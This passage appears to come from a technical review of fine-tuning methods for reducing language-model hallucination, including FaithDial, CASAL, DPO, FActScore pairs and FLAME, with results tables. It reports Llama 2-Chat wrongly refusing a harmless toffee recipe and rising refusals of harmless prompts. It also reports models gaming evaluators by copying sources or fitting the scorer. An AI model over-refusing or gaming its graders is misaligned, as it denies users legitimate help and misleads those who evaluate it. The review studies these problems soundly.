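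The 5.8% is almost certainly too low. Dziri and colleagues trained the critic on unedited hallucinations and on faithful replies that included the edited ones, so it may partly recognize the editors' style. Human judges rated only T5, and they found far more hallucination than the critic did in the versions trained on FaithDial:

| T5 training | Hallucination, critic | Hallucination, human judges | Cooperativeness (1 to 4) |
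| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original data | 46.5% | 55.8% | 2.97 |
| Original data, control tokens | 45.2% | 44.2% | 1.97 |
| FaithDial | 4.3% | 23.2% | 3.63 |
| FaithDial, control tokens | 5.7% | 20.8% | 2.55 |

If the critic misses as much in GPT-2's replies as in T5's, GPT-2's true hallucination rate after FaithDial training is probably above 20%. Human judges still found that editing more than halved T5's hallucination rate, a much larger effect than that of control tokens. The judges rated only faithful replies for cooperativeness, meaning how well a reply fits the conversation. Control tokens lowered this rating by about one point with either dataset, which agrees with the audit's finding that CTRL often copied the text regardless of the question.

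Part of the improvement carried over to other dialogue datasets. On TopicalChat, human judges found hallucinations in 41.0% of replies by T5 trained on FaithDial's edited replies, compared with 71.4% when T5 was trained on TopicalChat itself. On CMU-DoG, the film dataset, the corresponding figures were 48.4% and 68.4%.

### Replies that ignore the conversation

A reply can be faithful to a text and still fail to answer the question. Ghaddar, Alfonso-Hermelo and colleagues (2024), in *CHARP*, first examined this by removing parts of the conversation. They gave GODEL-base, a dialogue model they had trained on FaithDial, only the last turn. Its word-overlap score against the reference replies fell only slightly, from 15.5 to 14.3, and the critic flagged 0.3% of replies as unfaithful with or without the earlier turns. When they removed the whole conversation, the model no longer had the question,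 but the critic flagged none of its replies.

They then built a test of 2,160 items in which the supplied text contains one relevant fact and one distracting fact. In one item, a speaker mentions early on that her sister is a baker in France, and later asks where else the sister could work. The supplied text gives the number of bakeries in both France and Germany, so a good reply suggests Germany. Each item has a hard version, in which the model needs the earlier turns to choose the right fact, and an easy version, in which the last question contains everything necessary.

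Human annotators judged the replies of Llama-2 7B, either fine-tuned on FaithDial or prompted with three examples and no fine-tuning:

| Type of reply | Fine-tuned, easy | Fine-tuned, hard | Prompted, easy | Prompted, hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 36% | 27% | 26% | 13% |
| Answers, but adds unsupported information | 0% | 0% | 34% | 37% |
| Repeats the whole text, relevant or not | 32% | 35% | 12% | 9% |
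| Repeats only the irrelevant part | 20% | 19% | 0% | 0% |
| Claims not to know, though the text has the answer | 7% | 13% | 0% | 0% |
| Merges facts wrongly or has other serious errors | 5% | 6% | 28% | 41% |

Fine-tuning eliminated unsupported additions and most serious errors, and it raised the share of correct replies. But if replies with unsupported additions are also counted as answers, the prompted model answered 60% of easy items, compared with 36% for the fine-tuned model, and 50% of hard items, compared with 27%. Fine-tuning therefore reduced hallucination partly by replacing flawed answers with accurate statements that did not answer the question.

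Ghaddar and colleagues conclude that FaithDial training makes models lose the ability to take the conversation into account. The Llama-2 results support a slightly different reading. The share of correct replies was lower on hard items than on easy ones by 9 points for the fine-tuned model and 13 for the prompted model, so fine-tuning did not particularly harm the use of earlier turns. The fine-tuned model repeated the text about equally often on easy and hard items, which suggests that it often ignored the latest question as well.

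The false claims of ignorance probably come from FaithDial's instructions, which required editors to admit ignorance whenever the text lacked an answer. The critic missed all of these problems because it compares a reply only with the text. It flagged 16.0% of CHARP's own correct replies but only 0.6% of GODEL-base's replies to the hard items, even though annotators judged just 13% of those GODEL-base replies correct.

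### Penalizing unsupported words

Rewriting thousands of replies is slow. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Subspace Control*, used a dataset that marks individual unsupported words. They fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat 7B on RAGTruth, a collection of responses to supplied texts, with a loss of the form

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathrm{CE}_{\text{supported}} - \mathrm{CE}_{\text{unsupported}}$$

CE is the usual next-token loss, which is high when the model gives a word low probability, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Lowering the total makes supported words more probable and unsupported ones less probable.

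The two terms can push the same weights in opposite directions. The team's optimizer, SIFT, checks for this in each block of weights at every training step. Where the two updates are nearly opposite, it adjusts their main directions so that they no longer overlap. Elsewhere it behaves like Muon, an existing optimizer.

| Optimizer | Responses with hallucinations | GSM8K (school mathematics) | TruthfulQA | Training time |
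| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 73.2% | 20.4% | 30.2% | not applicable |
| AdamW | 39.1% | 17.4% | 28.9% | 8.1 minutes |
| Muon | 38.5% | 17.8% | 29.0% | 12.0 minutes |
| SIFT | 32.7% | 17.8% | 29.0% | 26.4 minutes |

Training with AdamW, a standard optimizer, and the same loss function gave an improvement of 34.1 points, compared with 40.5 for SIFT. The training signal therefore matters much more than the new optimizer, although SIFT's additional 6.4 points are well outside the reported variation of about 2 points. Scores on other tests fell only slightly.

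In one example from Huang and colleagues, the original model wrote that five people in Kansas had died of listeriosis after eating a company's ice cream. According to the article, five had fallen ill and three had died, and the model trained with SIFT gave both numbers correctly.

GPT-5.2 judged the responses, and a response counted as hallucinated if any part of it was. A model could therefore score better by writing less, as Llama 2-Chat 7B seems to have done when Li's team added example answers to its prompt. The other tests in the trial cover mathematics, general knowledge and language understanding, so they cannot show whether the new summaries still include the important information from the source, which is the main thing to check after CHARP. Huang and colleagues also trained and tested on the same dataset, so it is unclear how well the improvement would carry over to other texts.

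### Training on "I don't know"

When a model lacks a fact and has no text to rely on, it can only guess or abstain. Zhang, Diao and Lin (2023) argued in *R-Tuning* that ordinary instruction tuning pushes a model to answer whether or not it has the knowledge. Their method identifies the training questions that go beyond what the model learned in pretraining, then fine-tunes the model to decline such questions.

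*Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025), which uses the method, describes separating the questions simply by checking which ones the model answers incorrectly. Those questions get a training target such as "I don't know". Zhang and colleagues report that their models became better at answering known questions and declining unknown ones, and that the declining generalized to kinds of questions outside the training data.

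Checking whether a model answers each question correctly is an easy way to label the questions, but it mislabels some. On a four-choice exam, a model that only guesses would get a quarter of the questions right, and training would then teach it to keep answering them. The labels also have to match the particular model, as Kang's control experiment showed, so Cheng and colleagues made their "I don't know" dataset only for Llama 2-Chat 7B.

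Retrieval complicates the labels further, because a model that looks up documents may find a fact it never learned or retrieve a useless document. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* therefore also tests fine-tuning with documents in the training prompts. The model is trained to answer correctly when its own knowledge and the documents together let it, and to refuse otherwise. This should discourage the false claims of ignorance that CHARP found, where the model declined a question although it had been given the answer.

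### CASAL

Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to abstain without giving it any target text. Their method, CASAL (contrastive activation steering for amortized learning), permanently trains into the weights the kind of change that Ferrando's group made to activations while a model was running.

The team first sampled ten answers to each question. A question counted as known if at least seven were right and as unknown if at least seven were wrong, and they dropped everything in between. They then recorded the activations $a(x)$ at one layer, at the last token of each question $x$, and averaged them over each group. For an unknown question, the training target is

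$$t(x) = a(x) + \alpha\,(\bar{a}_{\text{unknown}} - \bar{a}_{\text{known}})$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. For a known question, the push goes the other way. Suppose, for illustration, that an activation is a single number that averages 2 for known questions and 3 for unknown ones, and that $\alpha$ is 2. An unknown question at 2.8 gets the target 4.8, and a known question at 2.1 gets the target 0.1. Two questions that were 0.7 apart are now 4.7 apart, which gives later layers a clearer signal for when to abstain.

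Finally, the team trained part of that one layer to produce the target activations. The rest of the network does not have to run during training, so CASAL needs less than a thirtieth of LoRA's computation per token. With only 640 training examples, it matched or beat the hallucination rates that SFT, DPO and GRPO (a reinforcement-learning method) reached with 12,800. The hallucination rate here is the share of unknown questions that the model answers wrongly, so this comparison does not count known questions that it refuses.

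CASAL's training loss contains no text, so the method presumably needs a model that already declines some questions. The unmodified model in these tests did, and it was also much stronger than Llama 2-Chat 7B. For example, it scored 77.5% on GSM8K, whereas Llama 2-Chat 7B scored 20.4% in the RAGTruth trial. The results may therefore not hold for older models.

Yang and colleagues tested each method on questions from a different part of the dataset than the training questions:

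| Test set and method | Unknown questions answered wrongly | Known questions refused | Accuracy on known questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA, unmodified | 50.7% | 7.9% | 95.8% |
| TriviaQA, SFT | 35.4% | 15.1% | 90.3% |
| TriviaQA, DPO | 33.8% | 16.3% | 88.1% |
| TriviaQA, GRPO | 33.1% | 18.1% | 87.3% |
| TriviaQA, CASAL | 32.4% | 11.7% | 90.1% |
| PopQA, unmodified | 74.4% | 18.2% | 91.1% |
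| PopQA, SFT | 24.0% | 20.9% | 85.7% |
| PopQA, DPO | 24.9% | 19.2% | 84.0% |
| PopQA, GRPO | 24.2% | 21.1% | 81.0% |
| PopQA, CASAL | 23.4% | 19.1% | 84.3% |

The four methods reduced hallucination by similar amounts. On TriviaQA, CASAL refused fewer known questions than the others, though still more than the unmodified model. Another table in the paper gives CASAL a refusal rate of 7.3% on TriviaQA, slightly below the unmodified model's. Both tables give the same scores for the unmodified model, so it is uncertain how much CASAL increases refusals, if at all.

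A test of transfer to EntityQA, a set of questions about named entities, has a similar problem. Yang and colleagues report that CASAL, trained on TriviaQA, cut the hallucination rate on EntityQA from 50.7% to 11.7%. But the unmodified model's hallucination rate and accuracy match its TriviaQA scores to two decimal places, which suggests a copying error. CASAL also did better than SFT, and that comparison does not depend on the unmodified model's scores. The SFT model answered 23.1% of the unknown questions wrongly and refused 29.8% of the known ones, whereas the CASAL model refused 13.8% of the known ones.

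CASAL barely changed scores on general tests such as MMLU and GSM8K. Yang and colleagues note that they tested only short answers and have not systematically tested reasoning models.

### Correct answers lost to abstention

Suppose that users ask 1,000 questions, of which the model knows 600 and does not know 400. On TriviaQA, the unmodified model would refuse 48 of the known questions and answer the other 552, getting 529 right and 23 wrong. (Refusals and accuracy add up to more than 100% in the table, so accuracy must cover only attempted questions.) It would also give wrong answers to 203 of the unknown questions, for a total of 226 false answers. The same calculation for the trained models gives:

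| Per 1,000 questions | TriviaQA, right | TriviaQA, false | PopQA, right | PopQA, false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unmodified | 529 | 226 | 447 | 341 |
| SFT | 460 | 191 | 407 | 164 |
| CASAL | 477 | 182 | 409 | 170 |

On TriviaQA, SFT removes 35 false answers but loses 69 right ones, and CASAL removes 44 and loses 52. Some of the lost answers became refusals and others became errors. On PopQA, each method removes more than 170 false answers and loses about 40 right ones. This ratio is close to that of Gekhman's relabelling, which removed about five wrong answers for every right one lost. Abstention training can remove more false answers on PopQA because the unmodified model guessed at three-quarters of the unknown questions there, compared with half on TriviaQA.

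Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how harmful a false answer is. Under Kalai's scoring rule, which deducts $L$ points for a false answer, CASAL improves the total score on TriviaQA only if $L$ is above about 1.2, and SFT only if $L$ is above about 2. On PopQA, both methods improve the score if $L$ is above about 0.2. These thresholds would fall if users asked a larger share of unknown questions.

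The example also leaves out the questions that the model gets right four to six times in ten, which are the hardest to decide. CASAL's labels favor answering when the model is right at least 70% of the time and abstaining when it is right at most 30% of the time. Under Kalai's threshold of $L/(1+L)$, these labels are suitable for any penalty $L$ between about 0.4 and 2.3. For a medical service with a penalty of 9, the threshold is 90%, so some of the questions labelled as known would need "I don't know" instead.

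## Preference training for factual accuracy

Judgements about which of two responses is better are easier to collect than the target responses that supervised fine-tuning needs. But preference training teaches the model whatever the judge rewards, and a judge who likes long, fluent answers may reward fabrication. The earliest study in this section is about summaries, where hallucination means a claim that the source text does not support. In the other studies, it means a false statement about the world.

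### Summaries that copy their source

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 to summarize Reddit posts and news articles. Hired labellers saw four summaries of the same text and picked the best one. The team trained a reward model on up to 60,000 of these choices, then used reinforcement learning to increase

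$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for summary $y$ of text $x$, $\pi$ is the model in training, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model. The second term penalizes the model for diverging from that copy, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. Without the penalty, the model could learn to produce strange text that the reward model scores highly.

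The researchers then read 30 summaries from each dataset and counted those that made only supported claims:

| GPT-2 774M | Accurate, Reddit posts | Accurate, news articles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No further training | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Preference training | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then preference training | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

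(The paper's text gives the accuracy after preference training as 90% and 95%, but these counts come to 87% and 97%.)

The improvement came from copying. After preference training alone, GPT-2 copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news, and copied sentences are usually faithful to the source. The model that had supervised fine-tuning first copied far less, 6% of the time on Reddit posts and 30% on news. Its accuracy was barely above that of supervised fine-tuning alone, and with 30 summaries per dataset, the difference could easily be due to chance. When these models paraphrased, they often swapped names or merged sentences wrongly, and preference training did little to fix that.

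The instructions told labellers to penalize inaccuracy and redundancy but did not mention copying. The labellers preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. They liked summaries from a program that copied the first three sentences even better. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labellers checked for copying because it was a quick way to confirm accuracy. On the Reddit comparisons, the labellers chose the same summary as the researchers 46% of the time. The researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, and random choice would give 25% agreement.

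It also mattered that labellers kept comparing the model's latest summaries during the main training runs. A version trained only on judgements of the original model's output often wrote inaccurate summaries of Reddit posts. *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, a 2020 follow-up, used a larger and more carefully collected set of comparisons. People preferred its models' summaries to both the human-written ones and those from much larger models that had only supervised fine-tuning. They were judging overall quality, which can improve without any change in accuracy.

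### Chat tuning and TruthfulQA

Llama 2-Chat's annotators judged helpfulness and safety, not factual accuracy, but the model's TruthfulQA scores still rose. Touvron and colleagues report that the share of answers that were both truthful and informative went from 50.2% to 64.1% for the 70B model. The other sizes gained more, up to about 24 points. *Truth Forest* (2023) also measured the 7B model and reports similar gains, with truthful answers rising from 40.8% to 63.0% and answers both truthful and informative from 37.5% to 58.6%.

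These before-and-after comparisons are more trustworthy than comparisons between papers, which report different scores for the same model. For the 7B base model, the share of truthful and informative answers is 33.3% in Meta's paper, 37.5% in *Truth Forest* and 26.7% in *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023). Papers also use different labels. *TruthFlow* (2025) uses "base" to mean the chat model with greedy decoding, so a reader could easily mistake that result for the score before chat tuning.

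Preference training may not have caused the rise, since chat tuning also included supervised fine-tuning, which can produce a gain of this size on its own. In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, fine-tuning the original 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, raised the share of its answers that were truthful and informative from 31.2% to 63.5%.

Chat tuning also added some errors. A refusal normally avoids fabrication, but when asked for a recipe for Christmas crack, a kind of toffee, Llama 2-Chat refused and falsely called it a dangerous and illegal drug. As Touvron and colleagues increased the share of safety examples in training, the model's refusals of harmless prompts containing alarming words rose from 15% to 27%.

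### The DPO loss

Reinforcement learning from preferences requires a reward model and a great deal of sampling during training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip both. They start from the same objective that Ziegler's team used. For a given reward $r$, the model that maximizes it has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

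The factor $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. It would take a sum over every possible response to compute, so nobody can use this formula directly. But taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

and $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt. When the rewards of two responses to the same prompt are subtracted, it cancels.

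The last ingredient is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard assumption about comparisons. It takes the probability that a judge prefers one response to be $\sigma$ of the difference in rewards, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Let $y_w$ be the preferred response and $y_l$ the other one. The loss for the pair is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma(\beta m), \qquad m = \log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

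The margin $m$ measures how far training has moved the model towards the preferred response relative to the other. Suppose that one biography of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma names his instrument correctly and another calls him a flautist. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss changes with the margin as follows:

| Margin | Implied chance that the first biography wins | Loss | Weight of the pair in training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
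| −4 | 40.1% | 0.913 | 0.599 |
| 0 (start of training) | 50.0% | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 59.9% | 0.513 | 0.401 |
| 20 | 88.1% | 0.127 | 0.119 |

A margin of 4 means the odds of the first biography against the second have grown by a factor of $e^4$, or about 55. In a text of 100 tokens, this takes an average change of only about 4% in each token's probability. The last column is the factor $\sigma(-\beta m)$ in the gradient, which gives more weight to pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

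The loss does not measure whether a response is true. It depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so it can fall while both biographies become less likely, as long as the probability of the flautist one falls further. Because the judgement covers a whole response, the loss also raises the probability of any false claim in the better biography. Rafailov and colleagues mention that a model should recognize a misconception that half of people hold without stating it half of the time, but their experiments concern sentiment, summarization and dialogue. Using DPO for factual accuracy requires pairs in which the better response is the more accurate one.

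### Pairs from FActScore and from model confidence

Professional fact-checkers needed about nine minutes to check a single biography, so Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, built their preference pairs automatically. They sampled several responses to each prompt, scored each one for truthfulness, and paired any two with different scores. The biography training set had ten biographies for each of 296 people, which allowed up to 45 pairs per person and 13,320 in total. The medical training set had six questions on each of 150 conditions and six answers to each question, for up to 13,500 pairs.

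They tried two scores. The first was FActScore, with GPT-3.5 splitting each response into claims and a small fine-tuned Llama checking them against Wikipedia. The second used no reference text at all:

1. GPT-3.5 splits the response into claims and rewrites each claim as a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?"
2. The first Llama 7B answers the question 20 times.
3. A simple program groups matching answers, and the claim's score is the share of answers in the largest group.
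4. The response's score is the average over its claims.

This confidence score relies on calibration, since a model is more often right when it keeps giving the same answer. However, as Tian and colleagues describe it, the score does not depend on whether the largest group of answers matches the original claim. If a biography calls Yo-Yo Ma a flautist and 19 of the 20 answers name the cello, the false claim scores 95%. The method can still work because a model seldom writes a wrong claim about something it answers so consistently, but it favors claims on subjects the model knows well.

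The wording of the questions also matters, because an ambiguous question can make the model look uncertain about a fact it knows. Asked "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?", the model might bring up basketball, and it would then look uncertain about the cello when it was only uncertain about what the question meant. Scoring whole claims also worked better than resampling just the names in a text, which takes less compute. In a comparison with 12 samples per claim, biography accuracy was 84.0% after training on whole-claim scores and 69.3% after training on name scores.

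### Accuracy on biographies and medical questions

Tian and colleagues fine-tuned each model on all the sampled responses, then ran DPO on the pairs. They compared the result with Llama 2-Chat and with two methods that don't change the weights. ITI shifts activations along a "truthful" direction, and DoLa contrasts the predictions of early and late layers. The table gives the average numbers of true and false claims per response, and the share of claims that were true, for people and conditions not in the training set.

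| Llama-2 7B | Biographies, true / false | Biographies, accuracy | Medical, true / false | Medical, accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12.2 / 5.2 | 70.1% | 11.8 / 6.8 | 63.5% |
| with DoLa | 13.4 / 5.8 | 69.6% | 9.7 / 4.4 | 69.0% |
| with ITI | 18.5 / 5.8 | 76.0% | 11.0 / 4.1 | 73.0% |
| Llama 2-Chat | 19.0 / 6.4 | 74.8% | 9.6 / 5.5 | 63.6% |
| DPO, confidence pairs | 11.3 / 2.1 | 84.6% | 11.4 / 4.8 | 70.4% |
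| DPO, FActScore pairs | 17.1 / 2.0 | 89.5% | 12.5 / 3.5 | 78.3% |

Preference pairs built with FActScore gave the best accuracy on both tasks. The resulting error rate was 58% lower than Llama 2-Chat's on biographies and 40% lower on medical questions. Compared with the supervised model, the model trained with DPO on these pairs made more true claims and fewer false ones. Llama 1 improved similarly, with accuracy rising from 56.8% to 81.2% on biographies and from 63.0% to 70.7% on medical questions.

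Confidence pairs did nearly as well on biographies but not on medical questions, where ITI beat them. ITI did much better here than on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, where it hardly changed Llama-2's score. Tian's team found ITI's activation direction using FActScore-labelled claims from the same task, so ITI had better training labels than the confidence method.

DPO also helped a model already tuned for chat, but by less. Training on preference pairs ranked by FActScore raised Llama 2-Chat's accuracy from 74.8% to 83.1% on biographies and from 63.6% to 68.2% on medical questions. Adding DoLa to the FActScore-trained Llama-2 lowered biography accuracy to 86.5% and raised medical accuracy to 79.4%, so there is little reason to combine DoLa with FActScore training. All of these experiments date from 2023 and used 7B models.

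### Better text, worse training

If more accurate responses make better training data, a natural next step is to let the model consult documents while writing them. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tried this with Llama-2 7B, using biographies of 500 people for training and 183 for testing.

| Llama-2 7B | FActScore | True claims | False claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 39.1% | 14.4 | 22.0 |
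| Base model with retrieved documents | 55.4% | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| SFT on the base model's own text | 37.9% | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| SFT on retrieval-assisted text | 35.7% | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO on its own text, ranked by FActScore | 41.6% | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO preferring retrieval-assisted text to its own | 23.5% | 12.7 | 34.9 |

The retrieval-assisted biographies were much more accurate than the model's own, but training on them made the model worse. The decline was small under SFT but severe under DPO, after which the model made almost three false claims for every true one.

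Lin and colleagues attribute this to unfamiliar knowledge. The retrieved documents contain facts that Llama-2 never learned, and without the documents, the model can imitate only the habit of stating such facts. This agrees with Kang's blind guesses and with the harm that Gekhman found from Unknown examples. The DPO pairs add another problem, because the retrieval-assisted text was always the preferred response. The model could lower its loss by learning any feature that distinguishes such text, including the amount of detail, without learning about accuracy. The claim counts fit this explanation. The DPO model made about 48 claims per biography, compared with 37 after SFT on the same kind of text, and slightly fewer of them were true.

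When the same model writes both responses in every preference pair, their source does not reveal which one is preferred. One model wrote both responses in each of Tian's pairs, but according to the paper's description of the data, that model was the first Llama, not Llama-2. Llama-2 thus seems to have learned from the text of a weaker, related model that probably knew few facts Llama-2 did not. Training text may therefore not need to come from the model being trained.

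Training Llama-2 on rankings of its own samples improved its factual accuracy by less than 4 points in the FLAME pilot, compared with 19 points in Tian's study. The people Tian's study asked about were all well known and the starting accuracy was 70%, so the model had more correct knowledge to draw on. The two studies also used different FActScore judges.

### FLAME at 70 billion parameters

Unlike a model that only writes biographies, a general assistant gets both requests that call for facts, such as a brief history of coffee, and requests that don't, such as a story about a pig who goes to the moon. For the main trial, Lin and colleagues built an ordinary assistant from Llama-2 70B for comparison. They fine-tuned it on 3,200 instructions with human-written responses, then ran DPO on pairs of responses that the model itself had ranked by how well they followed instructions.

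The paper's method, also called FLAME, changes both SFT and DPO for instructions that require facts. In SFT, the base model's own responses replace the human ones, so the training data should contain little that the model doesn't know. In DPO, extra preference pairs favor the most accurate of several responses over the least accurate, unless the two differ too much in helpfulness. GPT-4 judged how often each model's responses beat those of the ordinary DPO-trained assistant.

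| Llama-2 70B | FActScore, biographies | True claims | False claims | Win rate on general instructions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model, five examples in the prompt | 53.1% | 15.3 | 13.5 | not tested |
| Ordinary SFT | 44.7% | 21.1 | 26.8 | 27.1% |
| Ordinary SFT, ordinary DPO | 42.3% | 24.6 | 35.0 | 50.0% |
| Ordinary SFT, DPO for accuracy only | 47.1% | 19.8 | 23.9 | 40.8% |
| FLAME SFT | 49.5% | 19.9 | 19.5 | 29.1% |
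| FLAME SFT, FLAME DPO | 47.9% | 25.9 | 28.5 | 51.2% |
| Llama 2-Chat | 33.2% | 23.4 | 43.6 | 66.2% |

Ordinary training made the model more helpful and less accurate at each stage. FLAME reduced this loss of accuracy. Its final model scored 5.6 points higher than the ordinary assistant on biographies and was about equally helpful, but it was still less accurate than the base model. If each true claim earns a point and each false claim loses one, the base model scores +1.8 per biography, the FLAME model −2.6 and the ordinary assistant −10.4. A user who mainly wants to avoid false claims would have done better with the base model and a good prompt.

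Most of the gain on biographies came from changing the SFT data. FLAME's SFT followed by ordinary DPO scored 46.3%, and adding the accuracy pairs raised the score to 47.9%. Lin and colleagues write that methods like Tian's make models worse at following instructions. In their own trial, however, DPO for accuracy alone raised the win rate from 27.1% to 40.8%, so it did worse only in comparison with ordinary DPO.

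Llama 2-Chat 70B had the highest win rate and the lowest accuracy, with nearly two false claims for every true one. Its good TruthfulQA score is consistent with this because rejecting a popular misconception requires little detailed knowledge, whereas the model made 67 claims per biography, more than twice as many as the base model. In Tian's study, the 7B chat model was more accurate than the supervised model, but the test covered only well-known people.

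The FLAME results on TruthfulQA are hard to interpret. FLAME scored answers by their word overlap with the reference answers, using two measures, BLEU and ROUGE. Ordinary DPO lowered one score and raised the other.

### Conservative reward models

DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs, but reinforcement learning keeps generating new text that needs to be scored, and FActScore is too slow and expensive to score all of it. Kang and colleagues therefore trained reward models to predict a score of +2 for each true claim and −3 for each false one, the same values they used in their abstention experiments. With these values, an extra claim raises the expected score only if it is more than 60% likely to be true.

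A reward model also has gaps in its knowledge. Suppose a claim has a 30% chance of being true and should lose 1.5 points on average. If the reward model puts the chance at 80%, it awards a point instead, and training pushes the language model to make more claims like it. If the reward model's estimate is too low, the only harm is that the language model may omit a true claim. Kang and colleagues therefore wanted a reward model that gives low estimates when it is uncertain.

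Two reward models started from Llama-2 7B and trained on labels from FActScore. The labels on unfamiliar examples controlled how each model scored text when it had to guess. The "standard" reward model learned from text by GPT-3.5, which can write accurately about many facts unfamiliar to Llama-2 7B, so some of the unfamiliar examples had high scores. The "conservative" reward model learned from text by Llama-2 7B itself. What Llama-2 7B writes about unfamiliar topics is mostly wrong, so most of the unfamiliar examples had low scores.

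| Share of claims that are true | Biographies | Film and book plots |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 47% | 45% |
| Reinforcement learning, standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning, conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

The standard reward model greatly overestimated scores on unfamiliar subjects, while the conservative one did not. The language models trained with each made about the same number of true claims, but the one trained with the conservative reward model made far fewer false claims.

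The conservative reward model's caution may not be the only reason accuracy rose. That model was trained on Llama-2's text and then scored Llama-2's text, while the standard one was trained on GPT-3.5's. A reward model usually works better on the kind of text it was trained on, whether it tends to score too high or too low. A fairer test would train the conservative model on the GPT-3.5 text too, but with lower scores for the unfamiliar examples. If accuracy then rose as much, caution would explain the gain.

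The result is nonetheless consistent with the FLAME pilot. In both studies, using text from a better-informed source led the language model to make claims it had no means of getting right. One study used this text as the preferred response, and the other used it to train the judge.

### Length and detail

A model can raise its accuracy by saying less, and the claim counts show whether these models did. In the table, "before" is the same model trained without the accuracy pairs, which for FLAME 70B means the ordinary assistant after DPO. The last row comes from *Beyond Under-Alignment*, in which Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2-Chat 7B on pairs of biographies.

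| Claims per biography | True, before and after | False, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tian, Llama-2 7B, FActScore pairs | 12.2 → 17.1 | 5.2 → 2.0 |
| Tian, Llama-2 7B, confidence pairs | 12.2 → 11.3 | 5.2 → 2.1 |
| Tian, Llama 2-Chat 7B, FActScore pairs | 19.0 → 19.9 | 6.4 → 4.1 |
| FLAME, Llama-2 7B, own text | 13.4 → 15.4 | 21.8 → 20.7 |
| FLAME, Llama-2 70B | 24.6 → 25.9 | 35.0 → 28.5 |
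| Yuan, Llama 2-Chat 7B | 27.4 → 29.2 | 6.0 → 4.3 |

Training on FActScore pairs increased the number of true claims in every case, so shorter text can't explain those gains. Shorter text does explain part of the gain from confidence pairs, which removed about one true claim for every three or four false ones. That ratio is still better than the one abstention training achieved on TriviaQA.

The counts can't show whether the claims became easier to get right, since FActScore gives vague claims full credit. In an example from Kang and colleagues, the supervised model set the film *The Whales of August* in a fictional town called Eastport and named two sisters and the actresses who played them. After reinforcement learning with the conservative reward model, the model wrote only that two elderly sisters live together in Maine. For *Sam and Friends*, a puppet show, the supervised model invented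 a small yellow dog. The model trained with reinforcement learning described the show as a series of short films with puppets, which is wrong about the films but much closer to the truth.

FLAME had a similar effect on a biography of the little-known actress Marianne McAndrew. The ordinary assistant wrote a detailed account with many errors, and the FLAME model wrote a shorter one. Both wrote detailed and mostly accurate biographies of the better-known actor Ji Sung. It is desirable for models to be vague only about obscure people, and examples like these suggest that they learned to do this to some extent. None of the studies measured that extent by scoring how specific the claims were.

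GPT-4 rated responses from Tian's FActScore-trained models as less conversational than those from the supervised models in 77.5% of 40 samples for the first Llama and 65.6% of 32 samples for Llama-2. Some of the biographies also listed accurate facts out of chronological order.

### Fitting the scorer

A model trained on FActScore and then tested with it might learn to write what scores well instead of what is true. Tian's confidence pairs are good evidence against this, because they were made without FActScore, yet training on them raised Llama-2's FActScore on biographies from 70.1% to 84.6%. However, both methods use GPT-3.5 to split text into claims, so a weakness in that step could still favor both.

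Tian and colleagues also paid people to check responses from the first Llama, before and after training on FActScore pairs:

| First Llama 7B | Before | After | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biographies, human checkers | 58.2% | 84.6% | 26.4 points |
| Biographies, FActScore | 66.9% | 92.1% | 25.2 points |
| Medical answers, human checkers | 66.2% | 83.8% | 17.6 points |
| Medical answers, FActScore | 53.4% | 80.6% | 27.2 points |

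For biographies, the gain measured by human checkers matched the gain measured by FActScore. For medical answers, the checkers found only about two-thirds of the gain measured by FActScore, so most of the gain is real, but some may come from fitting the scorer. The checkers worked from the relevant Wikipedia article, so the comparison tests the scoring program but not Wikipedia as a source. Both the checkers and FActScore could count a true claim as an error if the article leaves it out.

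The check covered only the first Llama. The figures for Kang's reward models are less certain, because FActScore both labelled the reward models' training data and graded the final text. The improvement on plots, from 45% to 80%, is probably too large to be explained entirely by fitting the scorer, but a human check would be useful.

### Other kinds of question

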